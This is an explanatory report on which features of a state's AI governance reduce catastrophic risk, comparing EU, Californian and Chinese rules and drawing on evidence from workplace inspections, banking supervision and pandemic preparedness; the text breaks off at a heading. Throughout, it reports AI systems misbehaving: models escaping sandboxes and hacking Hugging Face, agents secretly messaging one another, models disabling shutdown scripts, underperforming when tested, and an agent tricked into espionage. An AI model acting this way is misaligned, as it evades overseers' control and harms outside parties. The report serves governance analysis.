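# Which features of a state's AI governance lower the risk of catastrophe

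## What makes a state's AI governance good at preventing catastrophe?

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and practices that governments use to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with issues like privacy, discrimination and faked images. A smaller part deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Governments worry about frontier AI partly because of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes or enables mass casualties, comparable destruction or a lasting loss of human control.

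Current bills in American states set the threshold for catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The European Union's definition is broader and includes violations of rights and environmental harm. This section uses the narrower definition. "State" here means not only national governments but also California and the EU, because both have written rules that frontier developers must take into account.

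### Three routes to catastrophe

People may misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A dangerous model may reach people whom nobody supervises, because someone stole it or its developer gave it away. Or an AI system may act against the wishes of those responsible for it, in ways they fail to stop.

In November 2025, the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's output by hand because it invented results.

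Theft and spread matter because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models afterwards. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined one, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated break-in to a corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Even a model that never leaves its developer is hard to delete, because training scatters copies over many machines. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

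The best-known warning about loss of control also dates from July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under internal evaluation got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving one another messages since 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant, and the company traced the intrusion to its own models only on 20 July.

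*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Theft and spread have their own category here because they determine whether a state can still do anything about misuse or loss of control. Those two also need separate treatment, since a rule that screens customers, for example, does nothing about an agent that has no customer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues for separating them because misuse comes from outside the system and loss of control from within it.

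### From a rule to a risk

A law lowers catastrophic risk only by changing what someone does, usually a developer, in a way that makes a disaster less likely or smaller. As a hypothetical example, if a rule covers half of the dangerous activity, developers obey it 80 per cent of the time, and obedience removes half the danger, the rule cuts the total risk by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. If any of these factors is zero, the rule does not reduce the risk at all.

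California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, failed to cover an incident of the kind it was meant to address. The law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, according to a law firm's summary, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Skadden, 2025). That seems to describe the OpenAI hack of July 2026, yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not reach it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). California could still sue, but only after the event. On 15 November,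 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a suit alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards, in the press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Even where a rule applies, the developer may not follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's second allegation, made in September, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it promised, including one for loss of control.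 These are accusations by an outside group, not court findings, but they point to a weakness in laws of this type, which hold a company to a text that the company wrote.

Even if a developer complies fully with the rule, its model may still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous model can pass even diligent testing. The size of a disaster also depends on what people do beyond complying with the rule, above all on how quickly someone reacts. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and ran for two and a half hours before the company shut it down. A more capable agent might need to be stopped within minutes, though this one did not.

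### Criteria, indicators and predictive validity

A criterion is a feature of governance that people believe lowers catastrophic risk. An indicator is something observable that an assessor uses to score a criterion. For example, enforcement capacity is a criterion, and the number of technical staff at a regulator is an indicator of it. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the intended outcome, which here would be fewer or smaller AI disasters.

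Seven criteria recur in debates about frontier AI:

1. Binding rules are legal duties whose breach can bring a penalty or an order.
2. Enforcement capacity consists of the powers, staff, expertise, money and independence that a regulator needs to detect and correct breaches.
3. Pre-deployment testing looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before a developer releases a model or puts it to use in-house.
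4. Security at AI labs keeps thieves, insiders and the models themselves from copying the weights.
5. Transparency, which includes incident reporting, lets authorities learn of serious failures and near misses while they can still act.
6. The power to halt is the legal authority and practical means to stop a training run, a release or the continued use of a model.
7. Political will is the readiness of those in power to accept costs in order to adopt and apply safety measures.

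An indicator can differ greatly from what it is meant to measure. National AI strategies are easy to count, and Stanford HAI counts them in its yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, but warns that the figures show "policy intent rather than actual progress". Counting laws can mislead in the same way. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined individual provisions in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. These countries would score well on testing in an index that recorded whether a country has an evaluation body, but not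 in one that recorded whether that body can block anything.

### Leverage

Even a well-drafted and well-enforced law does little if the state has no leverage over frontier AI. A state has this leverage to the extent that it hosts developers, hosts the computing power they use, or controls access to a market they want.

A state has the most direct control over AI developers based there, as the United States showed in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and allied governments lost access without warning. No other Western government could have forced this. But such control does not by itself make a state's governance good. The directive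 only restricted who could use two models, and the Hugging Face intrusion the following month began in another American company's tests, which export licences do not cover.

Computing power is almost as concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent. Stanford HAI notes that a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. But control over hardware is incomplete. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 top-grade chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

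How much leverage a market gives a state is disputed. The precedent for optimism is European data-protection law, which companies ended up following worldwide because running two systems cost more than running one. Schwab and colleagues review Christoph's argument that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. They also review Iradukunda's reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would be expensive. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for rules that change how a developer trains or safeguards a model, and Christoph's for rules that only require documents.

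The quality of a country's AI law matters little for preventing catastrophe if the country has no frontier developer, little computing power and a small market. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found. Those duties will affect a lab in San Francisco or Beijing only if the lab would rather comply than leave the market. No state has much leverage over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

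### Why "predicts" cannot yet mean a measured correlation

Researchers cannot yet test the seven criteria by scoring many states and checking whether the high scorers have fewer AI disasters. No AI catastrophe has occurred, two countries build most of the leading models, and the rules are very new. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California and New York enacted their frontier laws later that year.

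The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. The United States and China together account for eight state-years without a catastrophe from 2023 to 2026. If the yearly chance in each state is *p*, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)⁸, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 31 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from almost zero to nearly one in three. If good governance halved a yearly risk of 1 per cent, a study would need several thousand state-years with good governance, and several thousand without it, to detect the difference reliably. Theorists also don't know how the losses would be distributed. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of AI risk analysis, lists attacks on infrastructure, engineered pathogens and military escalation as separate classes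 of catastrophe, each with a loss distribution whose variance and tail are unknown.

Counting smaller incidents instead would bias the comparison against states that have frontier labs. California has frontier labs, a frontier AI law and a string of embarrassing incidents, so it would rank below a country with no labs, no law and no incidents.

### Four substitutes for outcome data

The remaining evidence is indirect and comes in four kinds. The most basic is reasoning about mechanism, which means checking whether each link in a causal chain should hold. For example, nobody can recall stolen model weights, so securing them beforehand should reduce risk in a way that no later order can. This kind of reasoning can show the direction of an effect but rarely its size, and it fails if its assumptions are wrong. The case for testing assumed that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does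 in use, which is now doubtful.

Near misses are a plentiful source of evidence. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes or done something similar. Most had caused no known harm in the real world, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one such test, where the task was impossible without escaping the sandbox, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. Companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs, so the total number of episodes partly reflects how much testing they do.

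People also disagree about what a near miss means. Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing the models in the Hugging Face incident as "going rogue". They say the models did as instructed, and they blame the people who switched off safeguards and built an insecure enclosure. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards were inadequate but also calls the behaviour misaligned. The logs it published in August support that description, since one agent's recorded reasoning called the intrusion "arguably unauthorized" before the attack continued. A state can address bad containment through security rules and inspections, but addressing bad dispositions requires limits on what a developer may train or run at all.

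Expert judgement can weigh considerations that no dataset contains. Bengio and colleagues, guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless measures by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting for proof. But the experts all rely on the same thin evidence, and no outcome has ever tested their forecasts. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, concede that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. In October 2026, two months after OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* still rated most components of loss of control as only weakly plausible. It concluded that governance cannot rest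 on probability estimates alone, not that governments may ignore the danger.

Other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, have decades of outcomes to study across many countries. But the results are hard to apply to AI because, unlike reactors and airliners, AI models can be stolen by copying files and may behave differently when they are being tested.

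## Which AI rules bear on catastrophe, and which address other harms?

Most AI rules have little to do with catastrophe. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for American lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They sort the harms these laws address into misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic damage from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Of these six, only security threats overlap much with the three routes to catastrophe, though the press calls laws on any of them "AI legislation".

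### A test for any rule

Three questions sort the rules that could lower catastrophic risk from the rest:

- **Reach:** does the rule apply to the most capable models, or to the companies that build them?
- **Route:** does it concern misuse that could cause mass harm, the theft or spread of dangerous models, or loss of control?
- **Timing:** does it act before the harm becomes irreversible?

The answer to all three questions must be yes for a rule to qualify. The questions resemble Curl and Rozenshtein's advice that lawmakers settle which harm a rule addresses, which actor it targets and whether it prevents harm or responds to it.

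When a rule has to apply depends on where the model is. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's servers, but nobody can recall published weights, so a rule on open-weight models has to apply before publication. A rule meant to prevent loss of control may have to apply even earlier, before the developer runs the model in-house, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

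The test works for rules on AI but does not cover defences. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish between weakening attackers and strengthening their targets. A law that makes laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA would fail the test on reach because it does not apply to AI developers, but it could still stop someone who had used a model to design a pathogen. A full account of a state's protection would need to include such measures separately.

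| Rule | Reaches the most capable models? | Route to catastrophe | Acts before irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, if the developer offers them in the EU | All three | Yes: duties begin during development |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only inside listed uses, such as hiring or medical devices | None directly; targets bias, errors and weak robustness | Yes, but only from December 2027 |
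| California's SB 53 | Yes | All three, on paper | In part: developers publish safety plans, but the law did not cover the July 2026 hack |
| China's generative AI measures | Only as services to the public in mainland China | Almost none; targets content, algorithms and data | Yes, for content |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, through their output | None; targets deception | No: labels go on finished content |
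| China's human-like interaction measures | Only as companions and similar public services | None; targets dependence, manipulation and banned content | In part: providers must build in safeguards |
| Colorado's AI Act | Only inside high-risk decision systems | None; targets discrimination | Yes, through impact assessments |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No: it applies to platforms and people who share images | None; targets intimate deepfakes | No: platforms remove images after a complaint |

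Most of the rules that don't lower the risk of catastrophe fall short because they target other harms, though several of them act early and carry penalties. The EU's high-risk rules come closest to being a borderline case, because they also cover AI that helps run power grids and other critical infrastructure, where a malfunction could kill people. But those duties fall mainly on whoever makes the grid's control system, and they don't address a frontier model that hackers use to attack the grid from outside.

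### One law moving two ways

The EU's AI Act appears twice in the table because its parts serve different purposes, and in 2026 they moved in opposite directions. In July, EU legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus. It delayed the duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

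The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission says it can now demand information from providers of the most advanced models, evaluate those models, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. During the Omnibus negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect these powers. An assessor who recorded only that the EU had postponed its AI Act would miss them, though they are the part of the Act that matters most for catastrophe.

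The preamble to the Omnibus gives practical reasons for the split: technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and compliance was costing more than expected. The split should therefore not be read as a decision to put catastrophe first. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing on the member states' delays. By March 2026 only eight of them had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, a step due the previous August. These delays did not affect general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises them itself.

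The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market such a system in the EU, and a provider whose system could foreseeably produce this material must have adequate safeguards. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. The Commission opened an investigation in January after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban does well on reach and timing because it covers frontier models and applies before a product goes on sale. It protects people from serious abuse but addresses none of the three routes to catastrophe.

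### What the Chinese texts cover

China has more binding AI rules than most countries, and they deal mainly with content and social stability. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the country's earlier regulations, including the 2023 measures on generative AI, focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. Since September 2025, the labelling measures have required providers and platforms to mark synthetic content.

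The newest rules in the table concern chatbots that imitate people. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) explains that they respond to fears about emotional dependence and information security. One of the stricter provisions bans AI partners for minors, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The draft prohibited providers and users from producing content that endangers national security, harms national honour or undermines ethnic unity, from conducting illegal religious activities, and from spreading rumours that disrupt the economic or social order, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026). A regulator could perhaps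 stretch "national security" to cover instructions for a weapon, but the rest of the list suggests that the drafters had speech in mind.

Loss of control and dangerous capabilities appear instead in the AI safety frameworks that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published every year since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, guided the drafting of the 2026 edition, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). These frameworks are guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

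Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, already went well beyond information content. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that it kept the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on content but added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to China Daily, the framework also warned that AI might one day become self-aware and try to escape human control.

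TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published a year later, relies less on speculation about self-awareness and more on what models have done. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example sounds like the Hugging Face intrusion. The preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI could advance beyond human control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, and TC260 wants research on shared rules for catastrophic risks, but the same passage gives innovation first priority.

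The framework lists seventeen risks inherent in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. One directly concerns loss of control. Two others bear on theft and spread, since they mention stolen weights and how easily people can strip safeguards from open models. Most of the remaining fourteen are problems like invented facts, bias, poorly labelled training data and leaks of personal information. Counting headings is a crude measure, though, and a separate chapter on applications deals at length with AI-driven cyberattacks, including attacks that an agent starts on its own.

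Official attention to catastrophic risks seems to be growing. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. The binding measures in the table do not yet reflect this attention.

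### Could content powers be put to other uses?

There is a good case against sharply separating these rules from rules on catastrophe. Under the 2023 measures, Chinese providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Other governments would need years to build a similar system. If Beijing decided to prioritise preventing biological weapons over controlling rumours, its officials would already know the companies, and the companies would be used to submitting models for inspection.

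Some of this conversion has begun. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that tests models, expanded a benchmark that had covered content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. AI Safety in China reports that the new version also covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains.

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes suggests that inspectors' skills could carry over too. The preamble to the Omnibus lists safeguards that providers might use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It also calls for providers to correct their systems when users get around the safeguards. Developers use much the same methods to stop a model from helping with a pathogen. An inspector who has learned to check whether a model keeps refusing when users are determined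 could apply that skill to more dangerous requests.

A related argument is that today's failures can be early signs of worse ones. If a company releases an image tool with weak filters and reacts slowly to complaints, it may be just as careless with a model that can write malware. This is plausible, but nobody has established how strong the connection is. A developer may work much harder on blocking help with weapons than on blocking offensive pictures, or the reverse.

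To use content powers against catastrophic risk, a state would first have to change what triggers them, as well as its priorities. According to techdatorom (2025), a small news site, the draft rules on human-like chatbots required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A threshold based on audience size suits content, because the harm grows with the audience, but it makes little sense for dangerous capabilities, since the models that attacked Hugging Face had no public audience.

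The rules would also have to cover models that the public never sees. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft rules excluded companies' in-house use and products for users overseas. A developer could therefore run a dangerous agent internally without being subject to them.

An assessment for catastrophic risk would need different standards from one for banned speech. An official checking for banned speech can sample a model's answers and tolerate a few bad ones. But if a model gives usable help with a pathogen in 1 per cent of attempts, a persistent user can expect to get it after about a hundred. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which matters more when testing for sabotage than for rumours.

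Suspension powers have a similar limit, because taking a chatbot offline doesn't delete the model's weights, and an open-weight model may have no single service to suspend. Until a state makes these changes, its content powers are evidence that it could build protection quickly, but they should not count as existing protection.

### Which risks do experts consider catastrophic?

Some experts separate catastrophic risks from other harms differently than the sorting test does. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, see how the others answered and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts estimated how likely various levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, were between 2025 and 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies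 carried on as before, and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changed. The five with the most severe expected harm were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, the panel still put all 24 above 5 per cent and five above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

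These numbers are hard to take literally. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied figure could be much lower, but the study does not show how much lower. The published probabilities are also averages, which a minority of very worried experts can raise.

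The study's definition of catastrophe probably explains much of why false information can rank beside weapons. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which is a far higher bar than the American bills set. But the study also counted intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The results support including misuse among the routes to catastrophe, but they cannot settle whether a collapse of democratic norms belongs in the same category as a pandemic. That is a decision about what to protect, and a state may reasonably care about both.

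Qiao and colleagues suggest a way to handle the disagreement. They rank information integrity among the most pressing current concerns and leave catastrophic risks to forward-looking assessment, which seems to reverse the priorities of the sorting test. But the responses they propose depend on whether people can undo the harm. For frequent, fast-spreading harms, they recommend quick containment. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance and the option to shut the system down. A state that followed this advice could address both sets of harms, but it would need different rules for each.

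### Scoring 21 instruments against 29 risks

In 2026, an independent analyst tried to measure how well existing governance covers the whole range of AI risks. The analyst scored 21 prominent instruments, including laws, voluntary standards, international declarations and company policies, against 29 risks. An instrument scored 0 if it did not address a risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if enforcement backed those provisions. The average score was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight areas, 58 per cent of the combinations of instrument and area had no coverage, and only 2 per cent had provisions with enforcement.

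Of the eight areas, alignment and control scored highest (1.04) and economic risks lowest (0.30). The EU AI Act scored 1.3 for alignment and control and 0.5 for security and conflict, while Anthropic's voluntary safety policy scored 2.3 for both. On this evidence, companies' own policies contain the most detailed provisions on catastrophic risk.

The scores warrant caution because a single analyst assigned them, although the analyst published the excerpts and reasoning behind each one so that others could check them. The scores also describe only the texts, not what anyone did because of them. Finally, the analyst reports that no voluntary instrument received a three for any risk, but an average of 2.3 is impossible without some threes.

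The low overall average is less meaningful than it appears, because specialised laws pull it down without making anyone less safe. A deepfake law, for example, should score zero on biological weapons. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by assessing all of a jurisdiction's official instruments together, though it too measures what the documents provide and not how well they are enforced. For catastrophic risk, the useful question is whether the instruments include, for each of the three routes, at least one rule that passes on both reach and timing.

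## What do other dangerous industries show about regulation that works?

A state can have a rule for each route to catastrophe and still be no safer if nobody checks whether developers obey the rules or if the rules demand the wrong things. AI has no record of disasters from which to learn where rules fail in these ways, but factories, banks, health systems, airlines and nuclear plants do. Researchers have used those records to study whether inspections, official powers, disclosure and preparation reduce harm.

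### Workplace inspections

The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit firms that have just had an accident. These firms are more dangerous than average, so comparing them with other firms makes inspections look harmful. But injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year, with or without a visit, so comparing the same firms before and after makes inspections look more useful than they are. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which makes it possible to avoid both problems.

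*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress, in testimony under the same title, that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The decline seemed to last at least five years, and the team found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

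Levine's team also had to deal with under-reporting. American employers must keep a log of injuries, but inspectors often find gaps in it and order better record-keeping, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if no more workers are hurt. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. The team therefore counted workers' compensation claims, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentives to record those.

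The researchers did not know the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size, instead of using a randomized control group as a clinical trial would. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate".

A later federal study chose workplaces for inspection by lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, covers 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces outside construction. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over four years. Only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and for those the estimated reduction was 4 per cent. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference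 this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger effect of 9 per cent over five years. Part of the gap is probably because inspectors visited 24 per cent of the control group within three years, which makes inspections look less effective than they are. The smaller estimate has the advantage that the researchers fixed the method in advance. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most.

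Levine warned Congress against reading too much into the good safety record of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. Members have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but a firm can't join or stay unless its injury rate is below that average, so members would look safe even if the programs did nothing. The same problem affects any comparison between AI developers that sign a voluntary code and those that refuse, since careful companies may be more willing to sign.

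These studies are the best evidence for enforcement capacity as a criterion, because random selection rules out most confounders, including national income and reverse causation. The effect is modest, between 3 and 9 per cent, though the studies don't measure how the threat of inspection affects firms that are never inspected. They also measure ordinary injuries, which a regulator could reduce without making a rare disaster less likely.

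### Official powers and disclosure in banking

Research on banking laws relies on comparing countries, because the laws aren't assigned at random. In *Bank Regulation and Supervision* (2002), Barth, Caprio and Ross Levine (not the David Levine of the workplace studies) surveyed bank regulators in 107 countries. Using data mostly from 1999, they examined how rules and supervisory practices related to the development, efficiency and stability of banks. They tentatively concluded that governments should be wary of relying too much on direct supervision, and that the policies that worked best forced banks to disclose accurate information and gave private investors the means and incentive to discipline them.

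Economists have two theories about why giving bank supervisors more power might help or hurt. In the first, banks are hard to monitor and depositors do too little of it, so a strong supervisor fills the gap. In the second, officials use their powers to reward allies, attract campaign donations or extract bribes. The Minneapolis Fed's *Rethinking Bank Regulation* reviews a 2006 book in which three economists tested both theories against survey data from roughly 150 countries. The results were closer to the second theory. Stronger supervisory powers were associated with worse outcomes, except in countries with the very best institutions.

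Reverse causation could explain some of this. A government that has just been through a banking crisis may give its supervisors more power, and data collected soon afterward would show strong supervisors alongside weak banks. Barth and colleagues tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence a country's rules but should not affect its banks in any other way. They acknowledged that it was hard to correct for it fully with data from a single point in time.

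A second line of research tested an official checklist. The Basel Core Principles are an international standard for banking supervision, and assessors grade countries on how well they comply. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness*, compared these grades with the riskiness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. Their measure of risk was the Z-score, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's returns would have to fall to wipe out its capital:

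Z = (average return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

Neither the overall grade nor any of its components had a robust relationship with the Z-scores, and the overall grade had none for the banking system as a whole either.

An earlier study, *Banking on the Principles* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Tressel, 2008), gave somewhat more support to disclosure. It found that banks had better financial-strength ratings from the agency Moody's in countries that complied with the principles on information. One such principle, which Demirgüç-Kunt quotes in a World Bank post, requires banks to keep adequate records and regularly publish statements that fairly reflect their condition. Compliance with the other principles had no robust effect. But an agency may give open banks higher ratings because it has more information about them, even if they are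 no safer.

The banking research gives some support to transparency and weakens the case for counting a regulator's formal powers. It doesn't show that those powers are useless, because researchers can measure what the law allows more easily than what supervisors do with it. Barth and colleagues warned that nobody had evidence for a long checklist "in which more checks are better than fewer".

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

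In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and ranked the United States first. The index is the closest precedent for a national score of readiness for an AI catastrophe, and the COVID-19 pandemic a few months later made it possible to compare the scores with how countries fared.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither the index nor a similar evaluation by the World Health Organization (WHO) was correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the index's correlation with death rates in the major EU countries and Britain changed greatly over time. At first, countries with higher index scores had higher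 death rates, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it had reached −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores had lower death rates, as the index's creators would have expected.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) carried out a much larger test, covering 177 countries up to the end of September 2021. They estimated how many people in each country had caught the virus and what share of them had died, then adjusted both figures for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as age, income, altitude and the seasons. They compared the adjusted figures with 12 measures of preparedness, seven of healthcare capacity and ten of social and political conditions.

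None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful association with either outcome. Countries where people trusted the government and one another, and where corruption was low, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent, and raising trust between people to the Danish level would have reduced them by about 40 per cent. It is far from certain that the relationship is causal, because trust between people is closely tied to income equality and low corruption, and any of the three could explain the difference in infections. The variables used in the adjustment also left about 61 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained.

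Trust seems to have mattered partly because a pandemic response depends on millions of people cooperating. Bollyky and colleagues found that in middle- and high-income countries, more people got vaccinated where trust was higher. They also found that people reduced their movements more where corruption was lower.

#### The defence of the index

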